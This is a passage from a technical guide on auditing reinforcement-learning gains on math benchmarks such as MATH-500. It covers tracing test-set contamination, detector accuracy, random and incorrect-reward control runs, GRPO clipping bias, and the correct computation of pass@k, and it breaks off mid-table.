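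These rates probably make the filters look worse than they are, since the Olmo team had already filtered some of the data and removed the easier duplicates. They also concern code, so they don't carry over directly to MATH. But Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in one of Olmo's reinforcement-learning datasets. The team has since fixed this error. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that the team concentrated its decontamination on a late phase of pre-training, where it expected memorisation to be strongest. A clean pre-training set doesn't show that the reinforcement-learning data is clean, so an evaluator has to search each dataset separately.

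### Tracing where a dataset came from

Text matching can find a leaked problem but doesn't explain how it got there, or which other datasets have inherited it. Huang, Liu and colleagues built a procedure called ATLAS to answer both questions:

1. Strip each dataset down to questions and answers, removing any instructions that its makers added.
2. Hash every question and go through the datasets in order of release, recording where each question first appeared.
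3. Compare the unmatched questions with the rest by embedding, and have a person check the proposed matches.
4. If more than 1% of the questions still have no known source, look for missing source datasets, add them and repeat.

ATLAS traced 1.45 million items to 20 original sources, leaving less than 1% unexplained. It then compared the data with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items. That total includes more than MATH-500 problems, because some datasets had taken in other whole benchmarks, such as Omni-MATH and HARP. It is also conservative, since it counts only matches with a similarity of at least 0.9 and the team saw many more at around 0.8.

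One leaked MATH-500 problem appears in DeepScaleR, a popular dataset of 40,300 problems. In the problem, Archimedes picks $x$ to make an expression small, Brahmagupta then picks $y$ to make it large, and the solver must find the best $x$. The MATH-500 and DeepScaleR copies differ only in spacing and formula markers. ATLAS traces the DeepScaleR copy to Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark, so a team could have removed everything labelled as MATH's test set and still trained on this problem.

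Choosing the similarity threshold still requires judgement. Another flagged pair describes the same number game on a row of nine cells. One version asks for a formula in $n$, while the other fixes the final number at $2^{40}$ and adds a genie to the story. Solving the first gives the answer to the second, but their similarity is only 0.9002, so a threshold of 0.91 would have missed the pair.

To see whether leaked problems affect scores, the team trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO on two datasets, with and without the contaminated items. The last column of this table averages seven other mathematics benchmarks:

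| Model and dataset | MATH-500, original → cleaned | Other benchmarks, original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DeepScaleR | 58.7% → 58.1% | 14.1% → 14.7% |
| 1.7B, DAPO-Math-17k | 59.7% → 58.5% | 14.6% → 15.0% |
| 8B, DeepScaleR | 73.0% → 75.9% | 24.4% → 26.1% |
| 8B, DAPO-Math-17k | 79.4% → 77.7% | 29.4% → 29.6% |

Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that removing leaked items doesn't hurt and even helps. The averages support this, but three of the four MATH-500 scores fell. The models scored 48.4% and 61.6% before training, so in those three cases cleaning the data reduced the gain by 6% to 11%. A small contribution from leaked problems would produce drops of about this size, but the evidence is weak because the drops amount to three to nine problems, the table gives one result per condition, and MATH-500 was also used to choose the checkpoints. In these runs, leaked training problems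 explain only a small part of the gain.

Repeating this experiment is slow, since each run took three days for the smaller model and seven for the larger one. A faster check is to calculate the gain separately for test problems that have a match in the training data and those that don't. Suppose 40 of the 500 problems have a match, and the gain is 25 points on those and 6 points overall. Then the gain on the other 460 is $(500 \times 6 - 40 \times 25)/460 \approx 4.3$ points. This figure is safer to report, although the matched problems may differ in difficulty from the rest.

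### The partial-prompt test

Most developers don't publish their pre-training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of it in what the model writes. Wu and colleagues did this by giving models only the beginning of each problem:

1. Cut the problem off after 60% of its text (they also tried 40% and 80%).
2. Give the model this fragment without a chat template, and let it continue with greedy decoding.
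3. Compare the continuation with the missing text, and count the exact matches.
4. Check whether the continuation also goes on to reach the correct answer.
5. Repeat the test with other models, and with problems published too recently to be in the training data.

For example, the first 40% of the $2^{24}$ problem is "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", and many questions could start this way. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, then solved it and boxed the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors, with five multiple-choice options.

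These are the shares of problems that each model completed exactly:

| Model | Benchmark | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
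| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B very probably trained on the text of a large part of MATH-500. When shown the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest in 273 of 500. Mathematical skill can't explain this, since the opening words don't determine the rest of the question. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation, because it never worked with 60% shown on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than either model. With 80% shown, the 5% completion rate on that benchmark indicates how often a model can guess a short ending. The AIME results follow the same pattern on problems of the same style. The model recalled some of the 2024 contest, held before its release, but with 60% shown it recalled none of the 2025 contest, held after it.

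It is much harder to tell how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score comes from memory. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% of them correctly, against 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. It may have recalled the answers, or it may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it. The model completed the text of 54.6% of the problems exactly. If it solved those at its usual rate without a template, 72.2%, it would answer 39% of all the problems correctly. Remembered answers might account for the other 14 points or so, but the completed problems could also be easier than average, or the model could have got the wording of some problems slightly wrong and the mathematics right.

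Wu and colleagues also found that the continuations contained coherent reasoning and even Python code. They take this as a sign that the training data included worked solutions. They argue that this memorization explains why random rewards raise Qwen's scores, but that claim needs its own control experiments. The partial-prompt test doesn't show what the same model would have scored without the exposure. It can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned from a problem without being able to recite it.

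### Planting test problems on purpose

Researchers can measure how contamination affects scores by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data included the test problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, did this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and MBPP. They took two copies of each of four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and pre-trained them on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For one copy, they also scattered five repetitions of both test sets through the first 2 billion tokens only. They then trained both copies on the benchmarks' ordinary training problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

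The contaminated copy's lead jumped when the test problems appeared in its training data but fell close to zero by the end of pre-training. The lead returned after post-training with fine-tuning or GRPO, exceeding 2 points in every reported comparison except one (the smallest Qwen, fine-tuned on GSM8K) and reaching about 4 points at most. A measured gain can therefore be 2 to 4 points too large even when the starting score looks clean and the post-training data is clean.

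Fine-tuning increased the contaminated models' lead only on the contaminated tests, while GRPO also produced a smaller lead on two related benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval (a second programming benchmark). Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that models trained with GRPO gain more general skill from leaked problems. The GSMPlus result is limited evidence for this, because its problems are edited versions of GSM8K problems, and remembering the originals could help with them. The planted copies also used the same prompt as the evaluation, so part of what the contaminated models learned may be the format.

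The leads are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, and the paper's formula gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way on the difference between two models that each score around 60%. That margin doesn't include the variation between training runs. The agreement across models and benchmarks is more persuasive than any single comparison.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pre-trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near the level of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, it jumped almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to essentially zero, regardless of how many copies the training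 text included. These models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics, which is unsurprising at that size. A model that can already solve most MATH problems would not show the same fall to near zero.

Later training on MATH's training split improved the models' predictions of the test solutions when pre-training had included fewer than 10 copies of them. It worsened the predictions when there had been more, apparently because the models forgot what they had memorised. This fits the GSM8K results, which involved five copies. There is no fixed number of points to subtract for contamination, because the effect depends on the number of copies, the size of the model and the amount of later training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outsiders don't know the number of copies.

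### Detectors after reinforcement learning

Most automatic methods for detecting whether a model has trained on a particular problem check whether the model assigns its text an unusually high probability. This is reasonable after pre-training or fine-tuning, which raise the probability of the exact text in the training data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers that the model generated itself, so it may leave no such trace of the question. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026) calls this stage a critical gap in detection research. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later reinforcement learning can also weaken the evidence of earlier contamination while the inflated scores remain.

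In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for contamination in the model's internal activity instead. Their method generates similar versions of a problem, blanks out key information in each, and records how the activity in every layer changes. They expect removing information to change the activity more for a training-set problem than for the similar versions, and rewording to change it less. The method combines these signals into one score, measured against problems known to be clean.

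They tested LaRA on three models with public reinforcement-learning data. For each model, they took 30 problems from its training set and 30 from AIME 2026, which none of the models could have trained on. The results are reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
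|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique (based on the model's outputs) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

LaRA was clearly the best method on LIMR, but both older methods beat it on Eurus, and no method did much better than guessing on Olmo. With 30 problems in each group, an AUC of 0.63 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.77, so even the Eurus result could be chance. All the clean problems come from one contest, AIME 2026, so a detector could score well by recognising that contest's style. LaRA also needs access to the model's internal layers, so it can't be used on models available only through an online service.

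LaRA would be of little use for picking out leaked MATH-500 problems, even if it performed as well as it did on LIMR. There, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean problems, it flagged 46% of the training problems. At those rates, if 10 of the 500 problems had leaked, LaRA would flag about 5 of them and 24 or 25 clean ones. If it flagged nothing in a model like the Olmo one, where it flagged only 4% of the training problems, that would be no reason to think the model was clean.

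## Use random and wrong rewards as control runs

Researchers can test whether a gain depends on the reward by training the same starting model again with a reward that carries no information about which answers are correct, keeping the problems, prompt, token limit and number of steps the same. If the MATH-500 score rises about as much as it did with correct rewards, the original gain isn't evidence that the model learned from being told which answers were right.

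The correct reward may still have taught the model something even if the control run's score rises equally. Two runs can gain the same number of points in different ways, and one gain may carry over to new problems while the other doesn't. But after an equal rise, the score gain can't be used as evidence of better reasoning, so that claim needs other evidence.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

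The best-known controls of this kind come from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. (This is a different Shao from the one who introduced GRPO.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems, with 16 answers per problem, and varied the rule for giving a reward of 1:

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
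| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's commonest answer out of 64 | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect label | it matches a commonest answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it contains a non-empty box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Chandak and colleagues dispute the starting score of 49.4%, but every row uses the same one, so an error in it would not change the differences between rewards. The abstract they quote also gives the format gain as 16.4 rather than 13.8. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same set-up, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved with random rewards and wrong labels. Its instruction-tuned version, which starts much higher, gained very little.

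The gain from random rewards is the strangest result. Rewarding answers by coin toss doesn't favour correct answers on average, even if most of the model's answers are correct, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Most of the rewarded answers are then correct, but so are most of the penalised ones, and the two effects cancel. Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, and eventually got gains of 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 problems in each step has any rewarded answer, and the other 63 contribute nothing to the update. With a probability of 0, the model didn't change, as expected.

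The incorrect labels still carry some useful information. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward can reinforce mostly correct reasoning. The grader must also be able to extract an answer from the response, so this is partly a format reward. Some of the labels may even be right, since graders reject some correct answers. This control also uses different training data, because it keeps only problems where the majority answer was wrong.

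Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points with correct rewards, but stayed roughly flat with uninformative ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%, gained a little over 7 points with informative rewards, and lost 11.5 points in the worst of the other runs. A random-reward control would therefore have given the result most people expect on Llama but not on Qwen.

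### Training on one problem

Another control keeps the reward correct but runs reinforcement learning on a single problem. Yiping Wang, also an author of *Spurious Rewards*, had earlier reported with other colleagues that this could produce large gains. When Shao and colleagues reran the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model gained 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 when trained on the full dataset.

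One problem can't teach a model geometry, number theory and probability, so nearly all of that gain must come from changes in how the model uses what it already knew or how it presents its answers. Like the random rewards, training on one problem often failed on other model families.

The result also depends on details of the training. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Shao and colleagues' rerun reached 54.8%, while the original team's released model scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Shao and colleagues left out an entropy term that the original method used, which they think may explain the gap. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) counts single-example training among several results that would be unexpected in traditional reinforcement learning. It attributes the conflicting findings to how well the model's existing abilities match the task.

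### Dividing the gain between the controls

People often subtract the random-reward score from the correct-reward score and call the difference the effect of the reward. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this mixes two things, and adds a majority-vote run to separate them:

$$a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{start}} = (a_{\text{random}} - a_{\text{start}}) + (a_{\text{majority}} - a_{\text{random}}) + (a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{majority}})$$

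Here $a$ is accuracy. The first bracket is the gain from training with rewards that carry no information. The second is the gain from rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Only the third requires an answer key. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with random rewards accounts for 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained. Subtracting it leaves 7.7 points, but the model could have gained 5.7 of those without an answer key. The remaining 2.0 could easily be noise, because these figures appear to come from single runs on 500 problems.

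Gao's own numbers are less useful than the equation. They come mostly from a simulator that reduces each problem to one probability. Random rewards change accuracy in it by no more than 0.3 points, so it can't reproduce the effect that needs explaining. Gao's "re-audits" of two published results are runs of this simulator with settings meant to resemble Qwen and Llama. They do illustrate the plausible point that an answer key helps more when the most common answer is less often right. When that answer was right 80% of the time, majority-vote training added 11.6 points and the answer key only 0.7 more. When it was right 35% of the time, majority-vote training lowered accuracy by 5.3 points and the answer key was worth 34.8 points.

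### How clipping can turn noise into a preference

Random rewards raised Qwen's score, even though they should have no effect on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

In their runs, the model wrote 1,024 answers and then went through eight updates of 128 answers each. After the first update, it was no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. GRPO tracks the change with a ratio for each token, $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}} / \pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability when the model wrote it and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is its probability now. If $A$ is the answer's relative score and $\varepsilon$ is the clip range, training tries to increase

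$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

For a rewarded answer ($A > 0$), this grows with $\rho$ until $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, then stays flat. For a penalised answer ($A < 0$), it is flat when $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$. In both flat regions, the token contributes nothing to the update.

With random rewards, $A$ has nothing to do with the answer, and its average is zero. Let $\mu$ be the average upward push from rewarded answers, which the average downward push from penalised answers exactly matches. The average update for a token is then

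$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that makes the token more likely. Below the range, clipping has cancelled the downward pushes, and only the upward ones remain. Above the range, only the downward ones remain. Clipping thus pushes a token back whenever it leaves the range, even though the rewards are pure noise.

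The size of the range depends on the token's old probability. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Limits the token can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | lower only |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | both |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | both |

A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper clipping limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore limit only its decreases, and the same is true of every token above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. A token at 0.5 can be clipped in both directions, and a rare token reaches its upper limit after a tiny increase. Over many batches, this could make the model increasingly favor the tokens it already preferred.

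Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw this kind of bias in a much simpler setting. They used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two actions with the same average reward, and the policy drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start. This drift didn't occur with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without clipping.

### Checking the clipping explanation

The derivation assumes that a token's ratio is independent of its reward. This is roughly true if each answer is used in only one update, because only earlier updates on other answers will have changed the ratio. The assumption fails if a team reuses the same answers for several updates, because a token's reward in the earlier updates will have raised its ratio.

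By the same formula, the average update for a token with probability 0.85 is zero unless that probability has dropped below 0.68. Clipping therefore counters a large drop in a likely token's probability and doesn't limit increases, but it doesn't steadily push that probability up. Wu and colleagues use the formula to make a stronger claim than it supports, that clipping keeps raising high-probability tokens without penalty.

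How much this matters depends on how often tokens leave the range. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured that in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026), using the same model, dataset and main settings as Shao and colleagues. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token answer.

Experiments that switch clipping off have given conflicting results:

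- Shao and colleagues found consistent gains from random rewards with clipping and no reliable gain without it. Removing clipping from the code gave erratic runs, some of which reached high scores. They also avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, which was more stable, but that meant an eighth as many updates.
- Chen and colleagues found that runs without clipping often improved and that runs with clipping sometimes got worse.
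- Oertell and colleagues kept clipping on and saw GRPO raise the score with one random seed and lower it with another. Two algorithms that follow the true average gradient more closely, RLOO and REBEL, stayed flat.

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping provides no useful signal. They calculate that, with realistic settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise with an average of zero. Accumulated noise grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth as large would match the accumulated noise after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, and 300 training steps contain 2,400. The true bias may be far smaller than their bound allows,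 so the calculation doesn't settle the matter either way.

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised abstract by Shao and colleagues, from February 2026, makes clipping the main explanation. That seems too confident given the conflicting runs. Clipping creates a bias towards likely tokens, but nobody has shown that the bias is large enough to produce a 21-point gain, and luck in individual runs clearly affects the results.

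### Code, memory or format

If random rewards strengthen the model's existing tendencies, they raise the score only when those tendencies happen to lead to correct answers. There is some evidence for each of three candidate tendencies.

Shao and colleagues emphasise code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution and makes up the output because it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28.0%. With most rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but reached as much as 95.6%. Averaged across rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. With correct rewards, the use of code fell again after the first steps while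 accuracy kept rising.

Further experiments encouraged the models to use code. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised the starting model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training that rewarded only the presence of the word "python" also produced large gains in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

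The forced Python sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any change of prompt raises this model's score. In the same paper, a paragraph of *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text, raised it to 68.8%, a bigger gain than the Python sentence gave. The better test rewarded only responses that contained no Python. The format reward then stopped raising the score, as expected if the gains came from code, but the incorrect-label reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Code therefore explains only some of these gains.

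Wu and colleagues, whose partial-prompt test found strong signs of contamination, argue that the model is recalling memorised answers. They think contamination has already made the tokens of the correct answers very likely, and that training brings the answers out by supplying the missing answer format. They also measured how much the text of the model's answers before and after training overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.56 to 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.19 to 0.28 on newly generated arithmetic. This fits memorisation, though any familiar kind of problem might produce more stable answers than long strings of decimals do.

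Memorization and code use are hard to separate, since the model may have learned its code from worked solutions to these same problems. But recall of final answers can't fully explain its accuracy. Shao and colleagues report that the starting model stays accurate on familiar benchmark problems whose numbers, and therefore answers, have been changed.

The third candidate is output format. With the default prompt, the grader could read 78.9% of the starting model's answers. If training raised this to 100% and left the accuracy of readable answers unchanged, the score would rise from 49.4% to $49.4/0.789 = 62.6\%$. That gain of 13.2 points is close to the 13.8 from the format reward, but it would leave about 8 of the 21.4 points from random rewards unexplained.

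The prompt affects more than format in this narrow sense. With *lorem ipsum*, 84.1% of the answers were readable, and 82% of those were correct, compared with 63% of readable answers under the default prompt. The default prompt evidently makes the untrained model worse at mathematics as well as at boxing its answers. Training with random rewards may have done little more than undo this damage, since the trained model's final score of 70.8% is no higher than the 72.2% that the untrained model scored without its chat template.

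### RandomCalculation

If memorised answers cause the gains, random rewards should fail on problems that the model can't have seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems and called the result RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Expressions have between 1 and 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. One with five steps is

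$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592$$

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0 and the model would have little to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. If $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ is the correct one, then

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

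where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on being within 1 of the answer and half on the relative error. For the expression above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, an answer 10% too high earns 0.45, and an answer of 0 earns nothing.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the problems with 5 steps and those with 10, using 700 for training and 300 for validation each time. The results were:

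- With the correct reward, performance rose steadily. It passed the level that the starting model reached when the researchers took the best of 16 attempts at each problem.
- With random rewards, training was unstable. The model stayed near its starting level or gained slightly, and the small gains faded as the problems went from 5 steps to 10. Labels taken from wrong majority answers gave similar results.
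- With an inverted reward, which gives high values to wrong answers and low values to right ones, performance quickly collapsed.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with the correct reward. Even then it never passed its best-of-16 level, and with uninformative rewards it fell below its starting point. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's general mathematical strength can't explain the gains on MATH-500, because that strength should have helped here too.

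### Is arithmetic a fair substitute for MATH?

The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every benchmark. It's weaker evidence that contamination explains the different results on MATH-500 and RandomCalculation, because the two benchmarks also differ in several other ways.

The most important difference is how confident the model is. Wu and colleagues note that 0.5 is a typical token probability on the 10-step problems, and use this to explain why random rewards fail there. Clipping favours tokens with probabilities above about 0.83, so by their reasoning random rewards should also fail on any unfamiliar task that the model finds difficult, whether or not MATH-500 is contaminated. The experiment removes contamination and lowers confidence at the same time, so it can't show which one mattered.

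The tasks also require different skills. A MATH problem usually requires an idea, a little calculation and a short exact answer, while RandomCalculation requires only a lot of precise calculation. Writing Python may help much less when the model has to make up the output of a long decimal calculation, so the code account might also predict failure here. The training data was narrower as well, with 700 expressions of one type instead of DeepScaleR's varied problems. The two experiments also measure different things, since a graded reward can rise without any more answers being exactly right.

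A closer substitute would be new competition problems on which the starting model scores about as well as it does on MATH-500. AIME 2025 is closer to this than arithmetic is. Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points on AIME 2024, which is older than the model. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This favours the memory explanation, but both contests are so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points.

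### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on uninformative rewards. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the full text, including the question, became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. They interpret the Qwen result as a sign that a shortcut formed from the question to a memorised answer.

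They then located the change by copying parts of one model into the other. The strongest effects were in the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20. Other research has linked feed-forward blocks to stored facts. The trained model scored 98% on MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked. Restoring the original weights in those blocks lowered this to 86% but had almost no effect on problems they classed as stable. On the newer LiveMathBench, accuracy on the corresponding problems stayed at 70%.

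These experiments show that a few layers account for much of the gain on those problems. It is less clear whether those layers store memorised answers, because Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition would also include a problem the model failed only because it didn't put its answer in a box. The original model scored 78% on this same set, even though it had supposedly been unable to solve these problems, which suggests that many were near misses.

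A later test weakens the suspected neurons only when a question looks leaked. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, it acted on 79, and 19 became wrong again. It never acted on the 100 LiveMathBench problems or the 30 from AIME 2025. This is good evidence that the mechanism treats familiar problems differently. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct, so either the method disabled only part of the shortcut or most of these gains have another cause.

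Yan and colleagues argue for memorisation, but they also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench that they suggest came from better formatting. The same problems improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards.

### Gains beyond the Qwen2.5-Math models

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because stronger models from other families also improve with random rewards. Their main example is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not gain in the same way.

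This shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues say that both the Llama base model and its teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Format could also explain the effect. Models fine-tuned on R1's solutions write long answers, and the clipped run limited them to 8,192 tokens, so training that merely shortened the answers could have raised the score.

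To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much random rewards distort the training signal. Suppose $n$ of 16 answers are correct. With correct rewards, the rewards of those $n$ answers, measured from the group mean, add up to $n(16-n)/16$. Random rewards reduce this sum by an amount with mean $n(16-n)/16$ and variance $n(16-n)/64$. The standard deviation is 1 with 8 correct answers and 0.66 with 14. Strong models get more answers right, so their training curves should be smoother, which is what Chen and colleagues observed.

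The average loss equals the original signal, so on average none of the signal remains, however strong the model is. The formulas also give the same result for 2 correct answers as for 14. The calculation explains why the curves are smoother, but not why the scores would rise.

In their other, more informative experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems instead of the easier DeepScaleR set, and its score fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without improving. The distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved at first on the same problems. These results fit the idea that random rewards help only when a model's preferred answers are already mostly right. They also support the worry about RandomCalculation, since a model can fail to gain from random rewards simply because the training problems are hard.

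### Observations that would separate the accounts

Each account makes its own prediction about when the gain from random rewards should survive:

| Test | If code | If memorised answers | If format |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same style and difficulty | survives | disappears | survives |
| MATH-500 problems with changed numbers | survives | disappears | survives |
| No reward for answers that contain code | disappears | survives | survives |
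| Credit for correct answers outside the box, and a higher token limit | survives | survives | disappears |

Changing the numbers in MATH-500 problems is probably the most useful test, because it keeps their style and rough difficulty while making memorised answers wrong. RandomCalculation changed the style, difficulty and answers all at once. Changing only the numbers wouldn't catch a model that had memorised the solution method, which is harder to distinguish from knowing how to solve the problem.

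No single explanation fits all the evidence so far. The gains mostly disappear on AIME 2025, which suggests memorization, but a small gain remains on LiveMathBench. Without code, the format reward no longer improves accuracy, but incorrect labels still do. A mixture of causes seems most likely for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and format and the unsuitable prompt perhaps account for half or more of the 21-point gain.

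### Running the controls

The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML 2026 recommends uninformative rewards as a standard diagnostic. A team doesn't need to decide between the explanations to use them. For a result on MATH-500, a reasonable set of runs is:

1. Train with the correct reward, and fix the number of steps and the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance.
2. Repeat with a random reward of probability 0.5, on the same problems and with the same prompt and token limit.
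3. Repeat with a reward for a non-empty box, to see what format alone is worth.
4. Repeat with the starting model's majority answers as labels, to see what the answer key adds.
5. Run each condition with several training seeds, since one random-reward run can rise and the next can fall.
6. In every run, record the share of answers with a readable box, the share that contain code and the share of tokens that clipping affects.

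Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so three controls with three seeds each would take around 1,700 GPU-hours. A team that can run only one control should probably choose the format reward if its starting model often leaves out the box around its answer, and the random reward otherwise. If random rewards don't improve accuracy, that rules out one explanation only for that model and dataset, so a flat result on Llama is no reason to trust a gain on Qwen.

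## Compute pass@k correctly

A rise in pass@1 can mean that a model now solves problems it never solved before, or that it more often solves problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. One common shortcut for computing pass@k gives the wrong number, and estimates are often noisiest at the large values of $k$ that matter most for the comparison.

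### The definition and its neighbours

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The benchmark score is the average of this over the $N$ problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The order of these two steps matters, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If a model solves one problem 95% of the time and never solves another, its pass@1 is 0.475. Putting that average into the first formula gives a pass@64 of almost exactly 1. The true value is 0.5, because the model never solves the second problem however many attempts it gets.

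Several other scores use the same $k$ samples. Suppose a model answers the marble problem eight times and gives 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 15 and 15. The correct answer is 7.

| Measure | Score on this problem | Reason |
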